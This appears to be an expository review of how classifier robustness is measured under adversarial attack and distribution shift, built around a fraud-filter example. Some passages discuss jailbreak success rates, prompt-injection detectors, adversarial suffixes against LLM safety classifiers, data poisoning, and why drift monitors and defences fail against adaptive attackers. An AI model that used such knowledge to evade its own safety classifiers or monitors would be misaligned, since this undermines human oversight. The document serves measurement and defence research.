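Researchers who test a classifier against attacks usually report the attack success rate, the accuracy under attack or the relative loss in F1. To compare these measures, suppose thieves disguise all 1,000 frauds in the original batch, and 400 of the 800 that the filter used to catch now get through. The filter now catches 400 frauds, misses 600 and still raises 200 false alarms.

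| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, among frauds the filter used to catch | 400/800 | 50% |
| Attack success rate, among all disguised frauds | 600/1,000 | 60% |
| Accuracy under attack | (400 + 8,800)/10,000 | 0.92 |
| Relative F1 loss | (0.80 − 0.50)/0.80 | 37.5% |

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, a study of Android malware, use the first version of the attack success rate, which leaves out malware that the detector misses without any attack. A detector that catches very little can therefore still have a low rate. This is a concern for the type of detector they study, whose score can't fall when an attacker adds harmless-looking features. They note that making an earlier detector of this type robust lowered its detection rate by about 13%.

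The choice of denominator also matters in Košťál and Jureček (2026). *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* describes using existing programs to alter about 44,000 Windows malware files and testing the results on EMBER, a widely used malware classifier. After alteration, 98.4% of the files that EMBER had originally caught got past it. The rate was 92.5% for all the altered files, but EMBER had already missed about 58% of the malware before alteration.

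An attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. Success is clear for fraud, but for jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a language model answer a harmful request) somebody has to judge the answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a success rate of 52.7% for one attack under one judging procedure and 6.7% under another. However success is judged, the rate doesn't include false alarms, the harm done by each success or how common attacks will be.

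Accuracy under attack is the share of test items that the classifier still gets right after the tester has attacked them. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), the standard tool for images is AutoAttack, a fixed set of several attacks, which the public benchmark RobustBench uses. The tester attacks every item, so estimating live accuracy from the result also requires ε. In tasks with one class of interest, however, testers often attack only the positives. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing detectors of machine-written text, leaves the human-written texts unchanged, for example. The number of false alarms then can't change, and the unattacked negatives can keep accuracy high. In the fraud example, accuracy under attack is 0.92 although the filter misses 60% of the fraud.

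Relative F1 loss is the fall in F1 as a share of its value before the attack:

(F1 before − F1 under attack) / F1 before.

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) calls the fall in score divided by the original score the "robustness degradation ratio". *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) calls it the attack success rate, so its figure of 89% means that the score lost 89% of its original value, not that the attack succeeded on 89% of inputs. Dividing by the original score allows a fairer comparison between strong and weak classifiers, but it can make a small absolute fall look large for a poor classifier. The measure also has F1's other faults, such as not showing which kind of error increased. If the filter still caught 800 frauds but raised 1,400 false alarms, the relative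 loss would again be 37.5%.

### High scores on tests without the attack

Košťál and Jureček also trained their own malware classifiers, one on a dataset organised by malware family and another on a more varied dataset organised by type. They computed F1 on ordinary files and separately measured how many altered files each classifier missed. They also tested data poisoning by adding altered malware labelled "harmless" to the first classifier's training data until it made up 0.5% of the total.

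The last two columns, calculated from the published precision and recall, show what F1 would have been if some or all of the malware in the test set had been altered. The calculation assumes that poisoning did not change how the classifier handles ordinary files.

| Classifier | F1, ordinary files | Altered malware missed | F1 if 1% of malware is altered | F1 if all is altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
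| Trained on families | 0.996 | 26.1% | 0.995 | 0.85 |
| Same, with poisoned training data | 0.996 | 92.8% | 0.991 | 0.13 |
| Trained on types | 0.987 | 72.9% | 0.983 | 0.43 |

Leaving the altered files out of the test set explains only part of the problem. Even with 1% of them included, F1 is still above 0.99 for a classifier that misses 93% of altered malware.

Some of the first classifier's high score did not reflect robustness. Košťál and Jureček attribute it to the many similar files in the dataset, and the classifier's F1 was only 0.43 on the other dataset's ordinary files. The miss rates may also differ from those in real attacks. The altered files had targeted other classifiers, so files aimed at these ones might have evaded them more often. On the other hand, nobody checked that every altered file still worked as malware.

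A second study concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text to take control of a language model that reads it. Developers can put a detector in front of the model to block such texts. Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven of these detectors in *PIDS-Bench*. The best one they trained themselves had an F1 of 0.988 on held-out data, where it blocked only 1.2% of harmless prompts. But it blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts on topics such as security and system instructions, taken from public collections.

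F1 on the held-out data gives little warning of this. If a tenth of the harmless prompts in that test had been of the difficult kind, F1 would have been about 0.975. Attacks also made up 53% of the test prompts, far more than in normal traffic. With the same error rates and one attack per hundred prompts, F1 would be about 0.61. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which also deals with these detectors, therefore measures only the miss rate among attacks and leaves readers to calculate the risk in actual use from how common attacks are.

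Shire and Kim tried every threshold for their three trained detectors, and none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while blocking at most 10% of the difficult harmless prompts. In one training run, the best detector was confidently wrong about roughly a third of all the difficult harmless prompts, including some written specially for the test, giving them a score of 0.9 or more. Shire and Kim suspect that the detectors learned to react to security vocabulary. A simple keyword matcher, which caught only 3.5% of attacks in the held-out data, still flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts. These prompts were chosen to be hard, so the rates don't estimate how often a detector would block an ordinary user.

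Another detector, based on the small language model DistilBERT, had a recall of at least 99% on attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial terms but only 43.5% on those phrased in terms of computer code. It also blocked about 25% of harmless prompts in legal texts, although this figure varied widely between training runs. F1 works out at about 0.59 for code alone, but it was 0.889 for all four areas together, down from 0.983 on the usual test. The drop in the combined score was a sign of a problem, but it didn't show that the detector was missing most of the code attacks and blocking many harmless legal prompts.

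### Hidden changes and invented ones

Yu and colleagues studied programs that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place, mark the areas that have changed and name the type of land before and after. The attacks altered each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255, too little for most people to see. Averaged over four datasets, the F-score for the map of changed areas fell by 23–32%, depending on the model. The score for the final output, which also requires the right land types, fell by 85–90%.

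They also measured three kinds of error separately. The results for one model, BGSNet, on two datasets show why this is useful.

| Images | Relative loss in final score | Real changes hidden | Unchanged area marked as changed | Detected changes with wrong land types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 89% | 34% | 19% | 98% |
| Cities | 91% | 3% | 47% | 98% |

The final score falls by almost the same amount in both rows. But on cropland the attack hid a third of the real changes the model had previously found, while in cities it hid very few and nearly half of the unchanged area appeared to have changed. An agency looking for illegal land clearing would worry more about the missed changes, and one that sends inspectors to every reported change would worry more about the false reports.

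The percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added. The rate for unchanged areas also includes false changes the model would have reported without an attack, so it somewhat overstates what the attack added.

### When F1 does fall

F1 responds strongly when many of the scored items are attacked and the tester knows their labels. Chiuseni and colleagues tested detectors of smishing (phishing by text message) on English and Swahili messages. They disguised test messages with altered characters, irregular spacing or a mixture of languages. In the worst case, one detector's F1 fell from 0.895 to 0.011. The test set had only about 71 malicious messages, so small differences between detectors are unreliable, but this fall is far too large to be noise.

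The fact-checking results are less straightforward. A retrieval-based fact-checker searches a collection of texts for sentences related to a claim, and a classifier uses those sentences to reach a verdict. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) added fluent but false sentences to the evidence for two datasets to push each claim towards the wrong verdict.

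| | Three possible verdicts | Six possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile share of the evidence | 3.1% | 7.4% |
| Largest relative F1 loss in a single run | 15% | 47% |
| Average relative F1 loss over five runs | about 7% | 48–50% |

The averages come from a separate set of tests that retrieved more sentences per claim. They suggest a modest effect on the first dataset and a real one on the second. But even without hostile evidence, the second fact-checker had an F1 of only about 0.27. After the attack it was about 0.14, close to the score expected from guessing among six verdicts.

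Qazi and colleagues put the hostile sentences only in the classifier's training evidence and kept the evidence for the test claims clean. The experiment is therefore another case of data poisoning, not adversarial contamination in the sense used here. F1 fell even though the scored set contained no attacked items, whereas poisoning the malware classifier left F1 at 0.996.

The difference probably comes from what each kind of poison taught the classifier. The mislabelled malware taught it that files altered in certain ways are harmless, which has little effect on how it classifies ordinary files. The false evidence, five sentences for every training claim, taught it a distorted relation between evidence and verdict, and the classifier needs that relation to judge every claim in the test. F1 can therefore reveal an attack that makes the classifier worse on the scored items, even if those items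 contain no hostile material.

An adversary who controls a share ε of the inputs can lower accuracy by at most ε if the classifier handles the other inputs as before. This limit doesn't apply to the fact-checking study, where 7.4% of hostile text could halve F1, because that percentage is a share of the sentences in the evidence rather than a share of the inputs. The hostile sentences made up as much as 35% of the sentences retrieved for the training claims.

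A theoretical result shows how much can depend on this distinction. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, consider a detector that has to tell machine-written text from human writing when an adversary can change a share ε of the words in each machine-written text. They define a quantity D that measures how far the machine's word choices differ from those of the human writer it most resembles. Under their assumptions, detection is impossible if

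ε ≥ 1 − e^(−D).

For example, suppose the machine is never more than 1.25 times as likely as a particular human writer to produce any given next word. Then e^D is 1.25, and an adversary who changes 1 − 1/1.25 = 20% of the words can make the machine's text indistinguishable from that writer's. The detector's worst-case false positive rate and miss rate then add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing, however long the texts are. If the adversary can change only a smaller share of the words, a suitable test can make both error rates as small as desired, given enough text. An adversary who controls 20% of the words in every machine-written text may therefore be able to make the detector useless, whereas one who fully controls 20% of the texts can lower accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

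### Adversaries who adapt

Many robustness tests use a fixed set of attacks chosen in advance. In the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, such a test measures the error for one particular Q, but an adversary can choose the Q that does the most damage to the classifier. The measured error is therefore only a lower bound on the error that an adversary with the same abilities could cause.

In the smishing study, Chiuseni and colleagues tested two detectors based on multilingual language models. Generic disguises lowered F1 by less than 3% in relative terms, but disguising only the words each detector seemed to weight most heavily lowered it by up to 35%. The detector that was more accurate on ordinary messages lost more F1 than the other under all three attacks at their highest intensity, although some of these differences are small enough to be chance.

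Yu and colleagues compared several levels of effort against the same six models. The table gives the relative loss in the final score.

| Change to the images | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.02–0.05% |
| Shift by up to one pixel | 1.4–3.2% |
| Attack designed for another model | 4.4% on average |
| Attack designed for this model, in one step | 47–60% |
| Attack designed for this model, in repeated steps | 85–91% |

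A developer who tested only with noise would have concluded that these models were extremely robust. The noise was also weaker than the attacks, typically about a quarter of the largest change allowed. The strongest attacks, however, require an adversary who has the model itself and knows the correct answers. Without that access, the average loss was small, though it reached 27% between two models with the same type of image encoder. Yu and colleagues warn against treating the small average loss as proof of safety, because they didn't try stronger methods of attacking a model from outside. The worst case isn't always typical, since the attackers in the phishing study described earlier used much cruder methods.

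Defences need the same kind of test. One existing filter for hostile evidence reportedly detected 94% of the attacks it was built to catch, which tend to produce garbled text. It detected 27–38% of the fluent sentences in the fact-checking study. Qazi and colleagues propose a new filter that detected 70–86% of those sentences, but they acknowledge that their adversary wrote them without knowing about this filter. An adversary who knew about it could try to match the vocabulary of the genuine evidence.

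*Evasion Attacks* (2026) credits the computer scientists Carlini and Wagner with showing that many apparent defences fail against stronger or better-tuned attacks. *Learning to Verify* (2026) gives one reason: a detector of hostile inputs can look effective when attackers target only the classifier behind it, but fail when they try to fool both. Alarms that watch for changed inputs have the same weakness. A defence can also make an attack's search method fail without making the classifier any harder to fool, so the defence looks stronger than it is. *Learning to Verify* recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how well those attacks work.

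An adversary can also repeat an attack until it works. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that a tester can raise the attack success rate of a jailbreak by repeating it and counting the best result. Success rates are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same number of attempts.

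Trying different attacks has a similar effect. If three attacks each get 30% of frauds past the filter, together they might get anywhere from 30% to 90% past it, depending on how much those frauds overlap. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting this combined share, which it calls union coverage, along with the success rate of the best single variant.

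The study by Herzog and colleagues comes closer than the others to testing against an adaptive adversary. They used five attackers, ranging from one that added random pieces of harmless code to one that had full knowledge of the detector and chose the most damaging addition at each step. One version of this last attack was designed specifically for their own detector. In another test, they replaced the original apps with the altered ones in the monthly retraining samples, so that an attack could affect later versions of the detector.

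None of the five attackers got any detected malware past the new detector, because its design mathematically guarantees that adding features to an app can never lower the app's malware score. The guarantee does not apply to attackers who remove or disguise the malicious code, and the study did not examine such attacks.

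## Do tests for changed inputs show that a classifier is failing?

A bank that waits months for labels can still compare this week's payments with older ones. If they look different, the fraud filter may be making more errors. Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test, and many alarms that work without labels rely on one.

### Comparing two windows

The bank saves a reference window, a set of payments from a period when the filter worked well. A live window holds the most recent payments. The test computes a statistic that measures how much the two windows differ, and sets off an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller changes but raises the false-alarm rate, the share of tests that set off the alarm when nothing has changed.

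One common statistic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, needs a single number for each payment, such as the filter's score. Write F(x) for the share of payments that score x or less. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two windows at any score:

D = max |F_live(x) − F_ref(x)|.

Suppose each window holds 100 payments and the filter flags scores above 0.5.

| Score | Reference payments at or below it | Live payments at or below it | Gap |
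|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 25 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 62 | 41 | 0.21 |
| 0.20 | 78 | 65 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the gap is no larger anywhere in between, D is 0.21. With n payments in each window, the usual threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 1.36 × √(2/n), or 0.19 for n = 100, so the test raises an alarm. But the filter flags ten payments in each window. Only the mix of low-scoring payments has changed, perhaps because of the new student accounts. If those payments are honest, the filter is no worse than before.

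Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once, so it can also detect changes that leave the scores alone. It starts from a measure of how similar two payments are, usually k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical payments and close to 0 for very different ones. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the live window − 2 × average similarity between the windows.

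If nothing has changed, payments are as similar across the two windows as they are within each one, so MMD² is close to 0. To set a threshold, the bank can randomly split old payments into two groups many times and see how large MMD² gets by chance.

A monitor also repeats its test, so the chance of a false alarm grows over time. If it runs one independent test a day with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%.

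The systematic comparison of tests for changed inputs began with *Failing Loudly* (2019), by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton. How well a test detects a change depends strongly on the kind of shift and on which features the test compares.

### Harmless alarms and silent failures

The KS threshold shrinks as the windows grow, from 0.019 with 10,000 payments in each window to 0.0019 with a million. With enough data, the test will raise an alarm for any lasting difference in the scores, however trivial.

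Whether a difference matters depends on where it is. Let M be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the relation from input to label stays the same, then

loss of accuracy = share of live inputs in M − share of reference inputs in M.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of argument to show that no monitor based only on features can respond perfectly to harm. The fraud filter gets 4% of payments wrong. If a third of all payments changed but 4% of the new mix fell in M, the filter's accuracy would still be 0.96, yet MMD would respond to the change.

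They also measured how often this happens, using 14 datasets with a known shift. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, and benign otherwise. An MMD alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate on unshifted data went off for every batch in five of the seven benign shifts. In one of those five, a dataset about income, accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

The tests can also miss a real failure, as in the earlier example where frauds replace honest payments that look identical. If 200 such frauds get past the filter, recall falls from 0.80 to 0.67 and F1 from 0.80 to 0.73, but a test on the inputs or scores can't detect the change, however large the windows. As Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tests for concept shift use prediction errors instead, which requires labels. They add that engineers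 often monitor changes in features as a stand-in for performance, although the two are only weakly correlated.

Label shift falls in between. When fraud doubles from 10% to 20% of payments, the share that the filter flags rises from 10% to 17.8%, so the true gap between the score distributions is at least 0.078, and it can't exceed the change in prevalence, 0.10. A test on windows of 100 payments would usually miss a gap of that size, while a test on windows of 1,000 would usually detect it. The alarm would correctly indicate a change, but F1 would be rising at the time.

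### A monitor for safety classifiers

Companies use safety classifiers to flag harmful prompts before a language model answers them. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a KS alarm on the scores of four such classifiers. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, then switched to 300 prompts of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The alarm compared a reference window of the first 100 or 200 scores with a live window of the same length, which moved forward one prompt at a time.

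Overlapping windows make the textbook threshold unreliable, so Leong set one by simulation. Leong recorded the largest KS distance in each of 50 streams without a shift and used the 97th percentile of those values as the threshold.

A run counted as a success only if the alarm went off after the switch and did not go off on a matching stream without a switch. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). With windows of 100, it took an average of 39.7 prompts to detect the change. The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms rather than missed changes. The alarm went off before the switch in 68 of them and on the matching stream in 45, including seven runs where it did both.

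The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. For paraphrased requests, it averaged 28 prompts with DeBERTa, a small classifier, and 70 with the much larger Llama Guard. For requests with an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to fool a classifier, it averaged 37 prompts with DeBERTa and 28 with Llama Guard.

These figures don't show that the alarm detects a failing classifier. Leong points out that the prompts were harmless before the switch and mostly harmful after it, so the experiment measured a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. A classifier that correctly gave every harmful prompt a high score would also set off the alarm. In a smaller test, an MMD alarm on the classifiers' internal features detected all 120 shifts, but that result has the same limitation.

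The switch was also complete, whereas real shifts often affect only part of the traffic. In a simulation, the KS alarm detected 80% of cases only when shifted prompts made up at least 20% of the stream. Another method, CUSUM, which adds up small departures over time, could detect a share of 4% but took about 930 prompts.

Variety among harmless prompts was a bigger problem. Leong calibrated the KS alarm for DeBERTa on one source of harmless prompts, then ran it on a mixture from five sources, including code and creative writing. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample of the mixture lowered it to 2.6%, but this works only while the mixture stays the same, and a new source of harmless prompts could raise the rate again. The evidence on CUSUM is contradictory, since its false alarm rate rose to nearly 100% on mixed traffic in one run and hardly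 changed in another.

### Predicting errors instead of differences

One way to detect shifts that harm a classifier's performance is to train a second model to predict the classifier's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. Its error predictors were weak, explaining less than 30% of the variation in error on four tabular datasets (R² below 0.3).

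A weak error predictor can still pick out inputs with large errors. Amoukou and colleagues use labelled data to choose two cutoffs, one above which an error counts as large and one above which a predicted error marks the input as risky. They look for the pair that catches the most large errors while at most 20% of the marked inputs are false alarms. The share of large errors caught, which they call power, ranged from 0.4 to 0.9 and stayed about the same after the data shifted.

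Suppose the bank's error predictor marks 3% of all reference payments as risky, made up of 2.4% that the filter gets wrong and 0.6% that it gets right. Later, the predictor marks 6% of live payments. If false marks are still no more than 0.6% of all payments, the filter must be wrong about at least 5.4% of live payments, compared with the 2.4% correctly marked before. The alarm goes off if that rise is larger than the statistical margin of error.

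The margins come from a confidence sequence, a type of confidence interval that stays valid however often one checks it. The limit on false alarms therefore covers all the tests over the monitor's life. But the limit depends on the assumption that false marks don't become more common, which would fail if new payments looked difficult but were easy for the filter. The predictor also uses only the inputs, so it can't detect frauds that look exactly like honest payments.

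On thousands of artificial shifts, the alarm detected 83% of those that the same test would have flagged as harmful using the true labels, and 11% of its alerts were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alerts were false.

Real shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on US census data from one state in 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. The alarm detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, although fewer than 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm from a test like this is therefore worth taking seriously, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the classifier still works.

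### Distance and damage

Nguyen and colleagues propose an alarm called CALD for tabular foundation models, which take a labelled table as input and classify new rows without further training. CALD tests how easily one can reverse a model's answers on new rows without worsening its answers on familiar ones.

The test uses a small set of familiar rows with known labels and a batch of new rows without labels. For 50 steps, it retrains the last part of the model to get the familiar rows right and to move away from its original answers on the new rows. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, these goals conflict, and the error on familiar rows stays high. If the new rows are unlike the familiar ones and the model's original answers on them had low confidence, the goals conflict little and the error falls. The test raises an alarm when the error is lower than in 95% of trials on unshifted data.

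The table averages the published results over the seven harmful and seven benign shifts. TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models. The confidence alarm uses the probability the model assigns to its top answer.

| Alarm | Goes off on harmful shifts | Goes off on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Confidence | 95% | 55% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

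CALD with TabICL does best, but it only modestly beats the simple confidence alarm and still goes off on almost half of the benign shifts. Some of those alarms are defensible. For example, CALD nearly always went off on a bank marketing dataset where accuracy had fallen by 4.4 points, just under the limit for harm. Nguyen and colleagues chose a training setting for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted, which a company wouldn't have, but they report similar average detection with one fixed setting.

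In a controlled test, Nguyen and colleagues moved artificial data points along the boundary between two classes, which changes the inputs without harming the classifier. CALD's alarm stayed near chance for a move of 0.7 standard deviations but responded to moves of 2.1 and 7.1. CALD therefore only partly distinguishes harmless changes from harmful ones, because it ignores harmless changes only when they are small. Nguyen and colleagues exclude pure label shift, concept shift and adversarial inputs from CALD's scope.

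Another approach is to monitor how the classifier uses its inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares how much each feature contributes to predictions on the training data and on new data. A change in a feature that the classifier ignores shouldn't affect these contributions, so it shouldn't raise a false alarm. But a classifier can use its inputs differently without making more errors, so this method also measures changed behaviour rather than harm.

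### Changed customers or a broken pipeline

Even when an alarm is correct, the bank can't tell from it how to respond. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One week, the recorded listening activity falls. People may be listening less, which makes more of them likely to leave. Or the software may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. The first case may require retraining the model and the second requires fixing the software, but the drop in recorded activity can look the same in both.

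Counterfactual model testing recreates each change on old data with known labels. If users' ages are missing from 60% of new records, it deletes the ages from 60% of the old records and fills the gaps the way the live system does. To reproduce a change in the users, it gives more weight to old records that resemble the current ones, comparing only features that the fault didn't affect. It then runs the model on the altered records and computes F1 from the old labels. Engineers can also leave out one fault at a time to see how much each repair would help.

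Leest and colleagues tested a standard method of estimating performance, which only reweights old records, and found that its accuracy depends on why the inputs changed. When users really listened less, its estimate of F1 was off by 0.01 on average. When the software had filled in zeros for half of the users, it was off by 0.16, worse than assuming that F1 hadn't changed (0.09). The method treated active users with missing records as inactive users, who are more likely to leave.

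In the main experiments, Leest and colleagues inserted the faults themselves and assumed that engineers had already identified them. In practice, a company can recreate only the faults its systems record, such as failed matches or outdated tables. The weighting also assumes that similar customers still behave as before, so the method doesn't solve the problem of concept shift.

### Attacks that no test can detect

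A two-sample test can easily miss an adversary who controls only a small share of the inputs. If hostile payments make up a share ε of the live stream, they can change F(x) by at most ε at any score. With ε = 1%, the true gap is at most 0.01, and the KS threshold doesn't fall to 0.01 until each window holds about 37,000 payments. Frauds that get past the filter also have low scores, like honest payments, which makes the gap even smaller.

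Some detectors therefore check each input separately. In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020) train a second network to rebuild an image so that the classifier gives the same probabilities for the copy as for the original. Rebuilding usually removes a small adversarial change, so a large difference between the two predictions suggests an attack. They set the threshold on normal images to limit the false positive rate, and suggest also using this difference to detect damaged images that lower accuracy. When attacks are rare, though, most of the inputs the detector flags can be harmless even if its false positive rate is low.

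Mathematicians have studied what the best possible test could achieve. In their idealised setting, a genuine sample is a list of n independent numbers from the standard normal distribution. An attacker sees the sample and alters it within certain rules. The tester knows the distribution and the rules but sees only the final list.

*Can We Spot a Fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) begins with a simple case. A genuine sample is a vector of n numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, so its length is about √n. The attacker must add a vector of at least a given length. If that minimum is 2√n, the attacker can reverse the sign of every number. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the result is just as likely as the original, and no test can tell them apart. If the minimum is much larger, the altered sample becomes unusually long and easy to detect.

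This attack works because the attacker sees the sample first. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) studies an attacker who must move each number in a sample up or down by a fixed amount. With 10,000 numbers and a shift of 0.6 standard deviations, an attacker who chooses the directions in advance raises the sum of the squared numbers from about 10,000 to about 13,600. In genuine samples that sum varies by only about 141, so detection is almost certain. But if the attacker sees the numbers first, Smirnov's formula implies that the false-alarm rate and miss rate of any test add up to at least 0.986, which is practically the same as guessing.

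The attacker exchanges values in a way that preserves the overall distribution. With a = 4, for example, the attacker moves numbers near 2.3 down to −1.7 and about 30% of the numbers near −1.7 up to 2.3. More numbers start near −1.7, so equal numbers move in each direction.

Larger changes are harder to hide, but the attacker can compensate by leaving more numbers alone. For large samples, Smirnov gives the exact share that must stay unchanged:

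G(a) = (4/π) × [e^(−π²/2a²) − (1/3)e^(−9π²/2a²) + (1/5)e^(−25π²/2a²) − …].

| Size of each change (standard deviations) | Largest share of numbers the attacker can change without detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 9% |

If the attacker has to change more than this share, a reliable test exists once the sample is large enough. Below it, no test does better than chance, even if the tester knows the attacker's strategy.

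Real attackers usually have less power than this. A thief doesn't see or alter other customers' payments, so can't balance the flows this way. Payments also aren't independent draws from a normal distribution, and the bank may have other information, such as a customer's location. On the other hand, Smirnov's tester knows the genuine distribution exactly, while the bank has only a sample of past payments.

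Mendelson and colleagues look for a general rule. Let T be the set of changes the rules allow, before scaling by a size r. They show that the largest undetectable r is about twice

w(T) = average over genuine samples X of the largest value of ⟨X, t⟩/‖t‖² for any t in T,

where ⟨X, t⟩ measures how closely the sample lines up with a change t. The rule holds if T is highly symmetric, meaning that whenever it allows a change to certain numbers, it also allows every change to those same numbers that is at least as large. Without that symmetry, the formula can greatly overestimate what an attacker can hide. The part of the result that guarantees detection extends to data with any distribution. The part that guarantees a successful attack has a version for independent, symmetric and bounded numbers.

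They suggested a refined formula for all sets T that allow each change in both directions, but Huang (2026) disproves it in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*. The counterexample includes Smirnov's attacker, who moves every number up or down by exactly a. Huang's test adds up cos(πx/a) over all the numbers x in the sample. Either move reverses the sign of a number's cosine, so the attack reverses the sign of the total. With 10,000 numbers and a = 1.5, the total averages about 1,116 for genuine samples and −1,116 for altered ones, with random variation of about 70. For large samples, this test detects much smaller changes than should be detectable under the refined formula. There is still no general formula for what an attacker can hide.

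## Can accuracy or F1 be estimated before labels arrive?

When deciding whether to keep using the filter, the bank would find an estimate of the filter's current accuracy or F1 more useful than an alarm that payments have changed. Label-free performance estimation uses old payments with labels and new payments without them to produce such an estimate. This is impossible without an assumption about how the payments have changed, and the available methods make different assumptions.

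### The same payments, two different scores

Suppose the filter's only feature is whether a payment looks suspicious, and it flags every payment that does. In the test set, 1,000 of the 10,000 payments looked suspicious, and 800 of those were fraudulent, as were 200 of the other 9,000. In a new batch of 10,000, only 300 look suspicious. Two explanations fit this batch equally well.

| Explanation | Frauds | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
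|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 456 | 240 | 216 | 60 | 0.972 | 0.64 |
| Label shift | 100 | 80 | 20 | 220 | 0.976 | 0.40 |

Under covariate shift, a suspicious-looking payment is still fraudulent 80% of the time, so 240 of the 300 flags are correct. Under label shift, fraudulent and legitimate payments each look as they did before, and the drop in flags means fraud has fallen to 1% of payments, so most flags are false alarms. The bank cannot tell from the unlabelled payments which explanation is true.

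Under either assumption, the bank can calculate the score by reweighting its old errors. Under covariate shift, each old payment gets the weight P_new(x)/P_old(x), which is 0.3 for payments that look suspicious and 1.08 for the rest. The 200 old false alarms then count as 60 and the 200 old misses as 216. Under label shift, the weight is P_new(y)/P_old(y), which is 0.1 for frauds and 1.1 for honest payments. The bank can find the new prevalence without labels with the adjusted count described earlier.

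*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be determined from the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels. This holds even when both distributions are known perfectly.

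A comparison of two filters shows why. Suppose they agree on everything except payments of one type, which one filter flags and the other passes. The difference in their accuracy is

share of payments of that type × (2 × probability that such a payment is fraud − 1).

Anyone who could estimate both accuracies without labels could therefore solve for the probability of fraud. Doing this for every type of payment would give the best possible filter for the new data. Garg and colleagues conclude that finding the accuracy is as hard as finding the optimal predictor. So no single method can be right under both covariate shift and label shift.

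### Average confidence and a confidence cutoff

The simplest estimate uses the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. If the filter passes a payment with a 10% probability of fraud, its confidence is 0.9. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. If the classifier is calibrated, its average confidence on a batch equals its expected accuracy.

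Knowing the correct probability of fraud for each payment would also solve the earlier counting problem, because the probabilities add up to the expected number of frauds. Moreo proves that calibration, counting and accuracy prediction are equivalent under distribution shift, meaning that a perfect method for any one could be used to solve the other two.

Calibration on old data may not carry over to new data, even under pure covariate shift. Suppose the filter sees equal numbers of two kinds of payment and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.9. It is right about all of the first kind and 80% of the second, so it is calibrated on that mix. If all the new payments are of the second kind, the average confidence is still 0.9 but accuracy is 0.8.

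Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, doesn't need calibrated probabilities.

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on old labelled data. For the fraud filter, it is 4%.
2. Find the cutoff that 4% of the old confidence scores fall below. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. Find the share of new payments with a confidence below 0.70. If it is 7%, the estimated accuracy is 0.93.

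On the new data, the share of payments below the cutoff has to match the share that the filter gets wrong, but they don't have to be the same payments, because high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence correct answers can cancel out. The method assumes that the cutoff stays right after the shift, which Garg and colleagues observed on many datasets but could not prove in general. On image and language benchmarks with several kinds of shift, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

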